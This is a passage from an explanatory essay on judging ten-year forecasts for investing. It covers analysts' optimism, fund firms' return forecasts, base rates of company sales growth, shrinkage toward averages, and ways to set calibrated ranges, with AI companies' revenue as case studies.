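For individual companies, the largest body of long-range forecasts comes from stock analysts. Their long-term growth forecasts reach only about halfway to a decade.

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok compared these forecasts with the earnings of American companies from 1982 to 1998. At the end of each year, they sorted companies into five groups by analysts' average forecast and followed the earnings per share of those that survived.

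| Group, by analysts' forecast | Median forecast, per year | Median growth in the first year | Median growth per year over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Third | 12.3% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Highest | 22.4% | 18.3% | 9.5% |

The forecasts were too high in every group, and the gap was much wider over five years than in the first year. In the highest group, earnings would have grown about 175% over five years at the forecast rate, but they grew about 57%.

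Analysts had some skill, because companies with higher forecasts generally grew faster, but they greatly exaggerated the differences. They expected the companies with the highest forecasts to outgrow those with the lowest by 16.4 percentage points a year, and the actual gap was 7.5 points. Much of that gap was predictable from dividend yields, because companies that pay large dividends have less left to reinvest and their earnings per share tend to grow more slowly. The two groups' yields differed by 5.9 points, leaving only about 1.6 points a year that could reflect the analysts' knowledge.

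Even these figures overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because they leave out companies that disappeared. Between the first and fifth years, 38% of the companies in the highest group dropped out of the data, compared with 23% in the middle group. Chan and colleagues therefore calculated the earnings of whole portfolios, reinvesting money from companies that disappeared in those that remained. By this measure, the highest group grew by 11.3% a year and the lowest by 8.0%, a smaller gap than the difference in their dividends.

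Chan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high forecasts. Analysts may look for evidence that supports their view of a popular company and play down the rest. They may also have an incentive to be optimistic, because their employers earn commissions when clients trade and fees from companies that like favourable coverage. In mid-2001, analysts expected American companies to grow by about 18% a year and foreign companies of similar size by about 11%. The researchers suggest that closer ties between analysts and investment banking in the United States may explain the difference, though American companies could also have had better prospects.

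More recently, Li (2025) also reported in *Horizon Bias and Equity Term Premia around Earnings News* that analysts' optimism grows with the horizon. Li looked for signs that investors share this bias by studying companies whose value depends mostly on profits far in the future. Their shares did worse around earnings announcements when analysts were unusually hopeful about the long term compared with the short term. Private investors also bought such shares heavily just before the announcements. This fits with buyers expecting too much of the distant future and being disappointed when results arrive, but the returns cover days rather than years.

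The analysts gave single numbers without ranges, so their errors show optimism but can't show whether they were also overprecise.

### Ten-year growth built into share prices

Share prices also imply ten-year forecasts. Chan and colleagues considered a share priced at 100 times the company's forecast earnings. At the end of 1999, shares priced this highly made up about 12% of the value of the American market. If the share costs a more ordinary 20 times earnings after ten years, the company would have to increase its earnings by 29.2% a year for buyers to earn 10% a year without dividends. Only about 5% of companies had grown that fast over ten years.

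Chan and colleagues found little sign that investors could pick out those few companies in advance, an ability that might have justified high prices. The companies that grew fastest had not been especially expensive beforehand, but they were expensive afterwards. Investors paid for past growth, yet earnings growth in one period was almost no help in predicting growth in the next. Sales growth was somewhat more persistent, so a forecast that a company will sell more in ten years is more reliable than a forecast that its profits will keep growing unusually fast.

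Low market returns may follow when analysts are most hopeful, but the evidence is mixed. Bordalo and colleagues found evidence for this pattern, which an investor might expect if analysts' hopes tend to be too high. Iachan and Riva (2024), in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, tested it again with forecasts from December 1981 to December 2022 and horizons of one to five years. They found that the link was unstable and weakened when they accounted for the market's price-earnings ratio or added years that earlier studies had not covered.

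Another test let the model use only information available at the time. From July 2007 onwards, growth forecasts had some power to predict returns, but only at short horizons, and there was no strong evidence that they added any predictive power beyond the price-earnings ratio. The two measures had a correlation of 0.68, so they contained much of the same information. It is well established that analysts expect too much growth, but it is much less clear that knowing this helps anyone forecast the market.

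### Ten-year forecasts of market returns

Many asset managers and investment consultants publish return forecasts, known as capital market assumptions, for shares, bonds and other assets. Dimensional's *Reality Check* compares ten firms' forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with actual returns. Dimensional, itself a fund company, searched the published material of 62 firms and found ten-year forecasts for that period from only ten.

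| Asset | Gap between forecast and result, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Shares, all regions | 1.7 to 6.8, averaging a little over 4 |
| American shares alone | 3.8 to 6.0, all forecasts too low |
| American bonds and inflation | 0.1 to 3 |
| American property companies' shares | 0.3 to 1.8, averaging about 1 |
| Commodities | more than 3 for the best forecast, averaging a little over 5 |

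The firms expected American shares to return between about 5.5% and 7.7% a year, and the actual return was 11.5%. An investor who put in $10,000 would have expected to have between $17,000 and $21,000 after ten years, but would have had almost $30,000. Every forecast for emerging markets was too high. Every firm also underestimated inflation, and no firm was consistently more accurate than the rest.

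Averaging the ten forecasts would not have helped much. Averaging worked for Tetlock's forecasters because some erred in one direction and some in the other, but all ten firms' forecasts were too low for American shares and too high for emerging markets. Firms that rely on similar data and methods can make the same errors.

The size of these errors does not show that the firms were overprecise. An 80% range of about seven percentage points either side, as in the earlier worked example, would have included 11.5% even around the lowest of the ten forecasts for American shares. The mistake would be to treat 5.5% or 7.7% as a close estimate.

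In this case, the long-run average return on American shares, about 10% a year, would have been closer than any of the ten firms' forecasts. But the same average would have been about ten percentage points a year too high for the decade that began in 2000, when American shares lost money. One decade can't show whether the firms or the long-run average is more accurate, because it provides only one outcome for each asset.

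*How'd We Do?*, by the investment consultant Callan, compares the firm's own ten-year forecasts since 1989 with the actual returns of a portfolio of 60% global shares, 30% American bonds and 10% American property. Returns were more often below the forecast than above it, but generally within one standard deviation. The main exceptions were the decades ending in 2008 and 2009, each of which contained two stock market crashes.

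Callan also checked 20 individual types of asset and found that returns fell within one standard deviation of the forecast about 75% of the time. A bell curve would give 68%, so Callan's ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide. The finance executives in Duke's survey did worse, with an average 80% range that included the ten-year return in only 6 of 13 cases. However, Callan was judging its own work, and the forecasts since 1989 overlap so much that they cover fewer than four separate decades. Callan concludes that such forecasts describe a reasonable range of outcomes but are not especially good at predicting the return of any particular decade.

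Callan also forecast the whole portfolio more accurately than the individual assets in it, because forecasts that were too high for one asset partly offset forecasts that were too low for another. Its ten-year forecasts for cash were among its weaker ones. Cash is very safe over a few months, but its return over ten years depends on interest rates that no one knows yet.

The investment firm Research Affiliates (2025) also reports favourable results for its own forecasts. When it grouped them by predicted return, the average actual return in most groups closely matched the forecast at both five and ten years. The main exception was a small group of forecasts between −2% and 0% a year, which were too high. This suggests that the forecasts were right on average, though they could still have been far off in any one decade.

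### What professional investors know about returns

Professional forecasts are better at ranking assets than at predicting how much a given asset will return. *The Subjective Risk and Return Expectations of Institutional Investors* (Couts, Gonçalves and Loudis, 2023) uses the long-term assumptions of asset managers and consultants for 19 asset classes from 1987 to 2022. When the institutions expected one asset class to return one percentage point more than another, it returned about one point more on average. Their expectations explained about 70% of the differences in average returns between asset classes.

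Most of that success came from knowing that riskier assets tend to earn more. Couts and colleagues separated out each institution's view that an asset would do better or worse than its market risk alone implied, and found that those views had no connection with later results. The forecasts explained only about 7% of the variation in returns over the following year, and the study did not test them against ten-year returns.

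Institutions adjust their forecasts sensibly when conditions change. Dahlquist and Ibert, in *Institutions' Return Expectations Across Assets and Time*, found that the extra return institutions expected for taking risk moved one-for-one with estimates based on information available at the time. But forecasts often differed between institutions by more than they changed over time, and the differences lasted. If one firm's forecast is always two percentage points higher than another's, at least one of them is always wrong, and neither seems to have learned from the results.

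Expertise may improve forecasts of risk more than forecasts of returns. In *The contested significance of financial expertise in predicting short- and long-term risk*, Jansson asked market professionals, private shareholders and students to predict the risk and return of stock indices over three months and two years. In general, the professionals were no better than the others at predicting returns, but people with more expertise predicted risk more accurately. Two years is much shorter than ten, but the result fits Callan's conclusion that its forecasts are better at giving a range than a single figure.

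### Which decade-ahead questions allow skill

Forecasters did best when the outcome depended on conditions that change slowly and that they could see at the start. A country can't build a nuclear bomb without years of preparation, and much of that preparation was visible to people who followed the subject. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions could reproduce most of the specialists' judgments:

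- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

A forecaster who reasoned this way in 1997 wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The example shows how a good forecast can work, but because this forecaster was one of the successes, it doesn't show how often such forecasts are right.

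Specialists on borders had no comparable advantage. Many countries have disputed borders or separatist regions, but few of those disputes lead to a change. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that break up a state. An investor can ask whether a ten-year forecast rests on a well-understood process that takes years to unfold, or only on a situation that could go several ways.

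Returns and profit growth are harder to forecast because other people react to what is already known. If investors can see that an industry will grow, they bid up its shares, and much of the future gain is already in the price. If a company earns unusually high profits, competitors try to take some of them, which Chan and colleagues give as a reason to expect that fast profit growth will not last. An investor can therefore correctly predict that there will be many more old people in ten years and that they will need more care, yet still lose money on shares in a care company.

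Forecasts of the gap between broad groups fall somewhere in between in accuracy. The institutions' forecasts were useful for ranking types of asset by average return. Analysts could tell faster-growing companies from slower ones, but they predicted a gap more than twice as large as the real one. Someone using such a forecast would do better to keep the ranking and shrink the differences.

The direction of the errors also varied too much for one correction to fit every field. Analysts expected too much growth. The ten firms expected too little from American shares after 2013, whereas Duke's executives had expected too much in 2000. Political forecasters slightly underestimated the probability of border changes and, at 25 years, overestimated the probability of new nuclear powers. Lowering every ten-year forecast to allow for optimism would have improved the analysts' forecasts but made the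 ten firms' forecasts for American shares worse.

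## Stating a ten-year forecast and starting from base rates

Different ten-year forecasts need different corrections, so an investor has to judge how much to trust each one. To do that, the investor needs a claim clear enough to check and a record of how similar claims have turned out.

### Turning a conviction into a claim

A forecast needs a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source for the figure. "This company will dominate its market" expresses a conviction but specifies none of these, so two people could look at the company in 2036 and disagree about whether it had come true. Decision analysts test the wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything about the future but cannot guess what the forecaster meant. The wording is clear enough if the clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking for clarification.

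An investor whose company has $10 billion of revenue might replace the conviction with three claims:

| Quantity | Threshold | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | At least $93 billion, including inflation | Financial year ending in 2036 | The company's annual report |
| Market share | Larger than any competitor's share of worldwide sales | Calendar year 2036 | A named industry survey, using its 2026 definition of the market |
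| Shareholders' return | Higher than the S&P 500's, both with dividends | End of 2026 to end of 2036 | A named data provider |

Any of these can come true without the others. A company can lead a shrinking market, and its revenue can grow quickly without rewarding shareholders who paid too much for the stock. An investor who was sure a company would "dominate" may find they are confident of only one claim. The chance that all three come true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so each needs its own probability.

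Vague words and missing data made many of the old forecasts that Open Philanthropy examined hard to judge. One 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The investor should therefore name a second source in case the main one disappears, and decide how to score the forecast if another company buys the business. Counting a takeover as a failure is harsh, but both that and voiding the forecast are clear rules. The choice matters because about half of all public companies cease to exist within ten years of listing, mainly through mergers and takeovers, according to *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), a collection of company statistics.

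Even "revenue" needs a definition. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly had sales of $13.1 billion in 2025. But fast-growing companies often quote a *run rate*, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. Figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) imply that OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion at the end of 2025. A forecast of "more than $15 billion in 2025" would have been wrong for sales but right for the run rate.

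Words for probability are just as vague. In 1961, American military chiefs gave an invasion of Cuba roughly a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy is said to have taken this to mean better odds, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. An investor who writes "very likely" in 2026 may take it to mean a different probability in 2036.

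Forecasts also need a fine-grained probability scale. Mellers and colleagues report that even superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest ten percentage points. Rounding does the most harm to forecasts of rare outcomes, since it turns a 1% chance into zero.

### Looking at other cases first

Most people forecast by studying the details of the case, such as a company's products, managers and plans. In a 1993 article, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo called this the *inside view*. Taking the *outside view* means ignoring those details at first and looking at what happened to others in a similar position.

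Their best-known example came from a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years, but he had not thought of this when making his own estimate. Kahneman's team took eight years.

Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which private equity investors estimated the return on a current deal, then wrote down the returns on two similar past deals they recalled. The estimates averaged almost 30%, compared with about 20% for the past deals. Nobody expected the current deal to do worse than the past ones. When given the chance to revise, more than 80% of those who had expected the current deal to do better lowered their estimate. The experiment does not show that the revised estimates were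 more accurate, and two remembered deals are a poor sample because people remember some deals more easily than others.

A large set of records avoids that problem. It also helps to look at the statistics first, because someone who has already built a convincing story about a company will find reasons why the statistics do not apply to it. As part of the training in their forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues advised forecasters to consider several groups of comparable cases before looking at the details of an event. They credited their team's success to five things, including training, so the results cannot show how much this advice helped on its own.

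### How often companies grow 25% a year for a decade

Suppose the investor expects the company's $10 billion of revenue to grow 25% a year for ten years. It would then reach $10 billion × 1.25¹⁰, or about $93 billion, the threshold in the revenue claim above.

Mauboussin and colleagues tabulated the sales growth of the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value from 1950 to 2015, including companies that later disappeared. They grouped the companies by sales at the start of each period, in 2015 dollars. The table shows ten-year growth after inflation for some of these groups.

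| Sales at the start | Ten-year cases | Median growth a year | Grew 20% a year or more | Grew 25% a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 5,740 | 9.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| $2 billion to $3 billion | 3,659 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| $7 billion to $12 billion | 4,198 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 3,909 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| More than $50 billion | 1,099 | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
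| All companies | 41,645 | 4.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Among companies that started with sales of $7 billion to $12 billion, sales grew by 25% a year or more in 18 of 4,198 cases, or about one in 230. These growth rates exclude inflation, but the investor's 25% includes it. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the investor's forecast is about 22% after inflation. Because 48 cases reached at least 20%, the base rate for that forecast lies between 0.4% and 1.1%. Sales shrank over the decade in about a quarter of cases, which few investors expect of a company they like.

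These decades overlap, like those in the stock market record, so one fast-growing company can count several times, and the 18 cases may come from only a handful of companies. In a separate count, the research group Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past half-century that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

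The table also leaves out companies that did not survive the full ten years, so the investor's chances are lower than the table shows if a takeover counts as a failure. It includes growth from acquisitions, so it overstates the odds for a company that does not plan to buy others.

An investor who starts from a base rate of 1% can raise that estimate given good evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose the company's sales rose 40% last year, and that such a year is ten times as common among companies that go on to succeed as among those that don't. The odds become 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. To justify saying 50%, the investor would need evidence 99 times as common among the successes. A strong feeling of certainty is not such evidence, and neither is a good product, since many companies that grew slowly had one.

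### Pulling the forecast towards the average

The investor also needs a middle estimate of growth. Mauboussin and colleagues recommend a formula that statisticians call *shrinkage*:

adjusted forecast = class average + weight × (own forecast − class average)

The class average is the typical result among comparable cases. A weight of 1 on the investor's forecast leaves it unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the class average. The same kind of weighting predicts sons' heights from their fathers' heights. The correlation between the two is about 0.5, so in a population of men averaging 70 inches, fathers who are 76 inches tall have sons averaging about 73.

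With a class average of 5% and a weight of 0.2, the investor's 25% becomes 5 + 0.2 × (25 − 5), or 9% a year. At that rate, the company's revenue after ten years would be about 2.4 times its current level.

| Weight on the investor's forecast | Growth a year | Revenue after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $16 billion |
| 0.1 | 7% | $20 billion |
| 0.2 | 9% | $24 billion |
| 0.3 | 11% | $28 billion |
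| 0.5 | 15% | $40 billion |
| 1 | 25% | $93 billion |

The 5% is a reasonable average for companies of this size, though it may be high. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) found that American companies starting with $5 billion to $10 billion in sales increased them by an average of 4.4% a year over ten years, including inflation. For companies starting with $10 billion to $25 billion, the average was 4.0%.

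The weight on a forecast should depend on how well past forecasts did. Suppose an investor's earlier growth forecasts were 15 points above the class average, and the companies then beat that average by 3 points. The weight is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. Few investors have kept such a record, so most must use someone else's. For stock analysts' five-year forecasts, the weight was between 0.2 and 0.46, depending on how one treats companies that disappeared.

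The persistence of growth is another guide. Mauboussin and colleagues found that the correlation between a company's sales growth in one period and the next was 0.30 for one-year periods, 0.17 for three-year periods, and 0.19 for five-year periods. They conclude that the typical growth rate should get most of the weight in any forecast of three years or more. None of these figures covers ten years, so using 0.2 for a ten-year forecast is a judgment.

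A correlation works as the weight only if the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes. They do when past growth is used as the forecast, but people's forecasts usually vary less. In 2016, analysts' three-year sales forecasts for about 1,000 large companies had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for actual growth since 1950. A forecaster who already leans towards the average should not make the full adjustment again.

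Mauboussin and colleagues treat that difference in spread as a sign of overconfidence. But best guesses should vary less than outcomes even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because nobody can foresee who will be lucky.

High profitability tends to last much longer than fast growth. The correlation between a company's ratio of gross profit to assets and the same ratio five years later was 0.82. An investor can therefore put far more weight on a forecast that a very profitable company will stay very profitable than on one that a fast-growing company will keep growing fast.

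Shrinkage corrects middle estimates that are too high or too low. If the investor expected sales to fall by 5% a year, a weight of 0.2 would raise the forecast to 3% growth. But shrinkage does not widen a range that is too narrow, and an investor can be as overconfident in a forecast of 9% as in one of 25%.

### Choosing the comparison class

Every case belongs to many groups, and the choice of group can change the base rate severalfold. Among all the companies in the table, 2.5% of cases grew by 25% a year or more after inflation, about six times the rate for companies the size of the investor's. Growth slows as companies get bigger, so size clearly belongs in the comparison. Narrowing the group further is harder to justify, because each restriction leaves fewer records.

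Investors often want to narrow the reference class to the company's industry. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, tried this for American companies with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, using five-year growth that included inflation.

| Comparison class | Cases | Average growth a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1 points |
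| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3 points |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7 points |
| Software only | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7 points |

Software companies grew more slowly on average than companies in general, but their results varied more. If growth followed a bell curve, about 9% of the software cases would exceed 25% a year, compared with about 5% of all cases. Mauboussin and Callahan argue that narrowing the sample cannot help an extreme forecast, because a subset can't contain a faster-growing company than the full set does. That holds for the fastest growth on record, but the probability of very fast growth can still be higher in an industry with a lower average.

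Growth also varied by period. For companies of the same starting size, it averaged 7.5% a year after inflation in periods starting in the 1960s and 2.4% in those starting in the 2010s, roughly following the growth of the whole economy. An investor who uses the full record since 1950 assumes that the next decade will resemble a mixture of all the decades in that record.

Lovallo and two colleagues, who ran the private equity experiment, recommend keeping a large class but giving more weight to the most similar cases. A simpler method is to choose two or three sensible classes in advance and compare their base rates. If these are 0.4%, 1% and 2.5%, the investor can take something near the middle and remember that it is uncertain. Choosing the class after seeing the results makes it easy to pick whichever one supports the original conviction.

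### When nobody has done it before

Sometimes no comparable company has achieved what the forecast requires. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, examined a projection that OpenAI's revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Of 18,897 five-year cases since 1950 in which an American company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, none showed growth that fast. The closest was the internet company AOL, at 103% a year, and it reached that rate by merging with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own.

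Success may still be possible even when the record contains none. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two rules of thumb for estimating the chance: divide 3 by the number of cases, or divide 1 by the number of cases plus 2. For 18,897 cases, these give about 0.016% and 0.005%. But the cases came from only 2,229 companies, and counting each company once gives about 0.13% and 0.04%. All of these estimates depend on the future resembling the past.

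A bell curve underestimates the chance of very fast growth. About one in a thousand past cases grew by 55% to 60% a year, while the curve allows for almost none. A bell curve puts OpenAI's projection about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, which would make it practically impossible, but Mauboussin and Callahan warn against taking that figure literally.

They also give reasons for forecasting growth above the base rate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok, and OpenAI's sales grew by about 250% in 2025. However, the record since 1950 already includes earlier technologies that changed the whole economy, such as the integrated circuit and the commercial internet. OpenAI also needs huge data centres, and large building projects often run late and over budget.

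So far, the evidence has favoured the optimists. By late September 2026, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Reaching $145 billion in 2029 would then take growth of roughly 27% a year for three years. Companies of this size still rarely grow that fast. Among those that started with more than $50 billion of sales, only 25 of 2,152 three-year cases had growth of 25% a year or more after inflation. Even so, the projection had a few precedents by September, after having none in February.

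Forecasters generally underestimated this growth. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored AI forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts of AI progress were often too slow. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last or growth would return to its earlier trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

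If growth could either stay fast or fade, a forecast halfway between the two may describe neither outcome well. An investor could instead give each scenario its own probability, such as a 30% chance that the fast trend lasts and a 70% chance that growth fades as it usually has, and update the probabilities as results arrive. Averaging the two growth rates would hide the main question, which is whether the fast growth will last.

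Todd's scoring is weaker evidence about ten-year forecasts. It covers 18 months in one industry, which has attracted attention partly because it grew so fast. A fair test would collect forecasts without precedent from many industries and count how many came true. Todd also notes that he may have been too optimistic about revenue. He predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Adding OpenAI's figure for September brings the total to about $150 billion.

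Older companies have broken records too. In 2017, The Economist cited an analyst who expected Amazon's sales to grow by 16% a year, from $136 billion in 2016 to about $517 billion in 2025. Mauboussin and Callahan had found no company with sales of $100 billion or more that had grown that fast for that long. Amazon's sales reached $514 billion in 2022, three years early. Mauboussin and Callahan now suggest that businesses built on software, patents and other intangible assets can grow faster than companies did in the past, because an extra copy costs little to sell. Such businesses can also decline faster, as the phone maker BlackBerry did, so the range of outcomes is wider.

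The forecasting company FutureSearch lists how long some large companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion of revenue. Microsoft took 28 years, Google 14 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. The list suggests that the fastest companies are getting faster. Because it includes only companies that succeeded, it can't show whether success has become more common.

A base rate can be useful and still turn out too low, as it did for Tesla. In 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion to almost $350 billion in 2025. Mauboussin and colleagues pointed out that no company of that size had grown by even 35% a year for ten years. Tesla's revenue in 2025 was a little under $100 billion, less than a third of what Musk had hoped for. But that was about 16 times the starting figure, a rate of growth that fewer than one in a hundred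 comparable companies had matched. Giving Musk's forecast a weight of 0.2 and a 5% average growth rate a weight of 0.8 would have produced a forecast of 14% a year, or about $22 billion in 2025.

As a company grows, it should also be compared with larger companies. Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, but a forecast for its next decade starts from $81 billion. At 25% a year, its revenue would reach about $750 billion by 2036. None of the 1,099 cases that started above $50 billion grew by 20% a year after inflation, and only ten grew by 15% or more. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's own filing warns that growth may slow sharply. An investor has good reason to forecast growth well above the base rate for 2027, but this year's growth is much weaker evidence about 2036.

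## Setting the range and checking it across horizons

Starting from base rates gives an investor a middle estimate, such as revenue growth of 9% a year, but does not show how far off that estimate could be. People who guess a range usually make it too narrow. An investor can instead estimate the low and high ends separately, divide the probability among all possible outcomes, or measure how far past forecasts missed. The range should also be consistent with what the investor believes about a single year.

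### Asking about each end separately

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

Forecasters can give both ends of an 80% range at once or answer a separate question about each end, as finance executives did with the two 1-in-10 questions in Duke's survey. Both methods should produce the same range, but Soll and Klayman found modestly less overprecision with separate questions. In one comparison, ranges given all at once contained the right answer 39% of the time, and those from separate questions 57%. Soll and Klayman suggest that the second question makes people search their memory again, so they find more evidence.

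This method needs only two questions, but it often produces ranges that are too narrow, as it did for Duke's executives. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found no gain in accuracy when 103 people forecast the temperature a month ahead. Both ways of asking produced 90% ranges that contained the actual temperature 74% of the time.

People may give narrow ranges partly because, as the essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues, they habitually give up accuracy to be more informative. If a friend asks what a share will be worth in ten years, "between $5 and $500" may be honest but is not much use. On this view, someone can give a narrow range without being sure that it is right.

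An investor can check whether a range is too narrow by judging it as if someone else had written it. Haran and colleagues describe research in which some people produced 90% ranges and others, asked how likely those ranges were to be right, gave estimates below 90%. If an investor returns to an "80% range" a week later and thinks there is a 40% chance of a result outside it, the range is too narrow.

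### Spreading probability over every outcome

Haran and colleagues' own method lists all the possible outcomes in bands and asks for the probability of each, with a total of 100%. An investor forecasting the market's annualised return over ten years might fill in the bands like this:

| Annualised return | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below −4% | 3% |
| −4% to 0% | 9% |
| 0% to 4% | 24% |
| 4% to 8% | 32% |
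| 8% to 12% | 21% |
| 12% to 16% | 8% |
| Above 16% | 3% |

Cutting off 10% of the probability at each end leaves an 80% range of about −1% to 12.5%. The table also gives an 88% chance of a gain and a middle estimate of a little under 6%, but it does not show how sure the investor feels.

Haran and colleagues compared this method with asking directly for a 90% range. The table shows how often each kind of range contained the right answer.

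| What people estimated | People | Range given directly | Range from bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The bands helped by widening the ranges, from 24°F to 32°F on average in Pittsburgh and from 18 to 36 years for the presidents. The middles of the ranges were no closer to the truth. The method therefore reduces overprecision but does not correct an investor's overly optimistic forecast. Even the wider ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time in two of the three experiments.

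The width of the bands affects the range people give. In the Washington experiment, people given ten bands put some probability on 4.2 of them on average, and people given twenty narrower bands used 6.4. The extra bands they used did not make up for the narrower width, so their ranges were narrower overall. An investor may therefore get a narrower range with one-point bands than with four-point bands, and could try both.

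The bands must also include outcomes the investor thinks unlikely. Haran and colleagues give the example of an online calculator from Freddie Mac, a large American mortgage company, which helped people decide whether to buy a home. It accepted only annual house price growth between 0% and 100%. From 2007 to early 2010, average American house prices fell, at one point by 12% a year, but the calculator rejected negative numbers until December 2010.

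### Wider ranges without less certainty

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, questioned whether assigning probabilities to bands of outcomes makes people less overconfident. A person who sees eight bands may feel obliged to give most of them some probability, even those they consider impossible. That would widen the range without changing what the person believes.

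To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in bands, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. All of them estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the actual score, and chose whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on it.

On average, the fans put that chance at 60.5%, but they were right only 37.7% of the time. Those who filled in bands put it about four points higher than those who only made a prediction. They were also more willing to bet, though that difference could be due to chance. In a study of 1,816 people predicting other people's preferences, filling in bands raised confidence whether they did it before or after making their best guess, and it did not make the guesses more accurate.

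Across ten studies, filling in bands sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. They conclude that assigning probabilities tends to reinforce what people already believe.

They also confirmed in most of their comparisons that bands produce wider ranges. Both results can be true because the width of a range is a poor guide to how sure someone feels. Among the football fans, willingness to bet had almost no correlation with the width of the 90% range, but it had a correlation of 0.28 with both stated confidence and the estimated chance of being right.

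Investors can therefore use bands to set a range, but should not treat any extra certainty they feel afterwards as evidence. They should also fill in the bands for every new forecast. Haran and colleagues found that people gave wider ranges on later questions after practising with bands, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this. The forecasts in these experiments covered at most about a month, so it is unclear how well the method works over ten years.

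### Using the errors of past forecasts

An investor can also base a range on past forecast errors instead of their own judgment. They collect past forecasts with the same horizon, measure how far each one missed, and put a range of that size around the new forecast. If ten-year forecasts of some quantity have had errors with a standard deviation of 20%, and the errors follow a bell curve, the 80% range is about 26% either side. A new forecast of 100 would then have a range of 74 to 126.

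*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested this on the yearly outlooks of the US Energy Information Administration, which project energy prices, production and use decades ahead. It set ranges for 18 quantities from outlooks and results up to 2002, then scored them against outlooks from 2003 to 2014 at horizons of up to 12 years. The score rewarded ranges for being narrow as well as for containing the outcome.

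A bell curve based on past errors did best for nine of the 18 quantities and second best for five more. For three others, the best range was based on how much the quantity had changed over periods of the same length. This method is useful to an investor who has no record of past forecasts but has a long history of the quantity.

The agency also published high and low scenarios, but on average only 14% of the actual values fell between them. These scenarios show what happens if a few assumptions change, and the agency gives them no probability. A company's "best case" and "worst case" may also have no probability attached, so an investor may be wrong to treat them as the ends of a range.

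Past errors were less useful for correcting the forecast itself. Kaack and colleagues found that, for most quantities, adjusting new forecasts to offset past errors, such as lowering them because earlier ones were usually too high, made them worse. This was because the direction of the errors did not last. It is therefore safer to use past errors to set the width of the range than to move its middle, unless there is good evidence that the bias persists, as there is for stock analysts' growth forecasts.

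### What a record of errors needs

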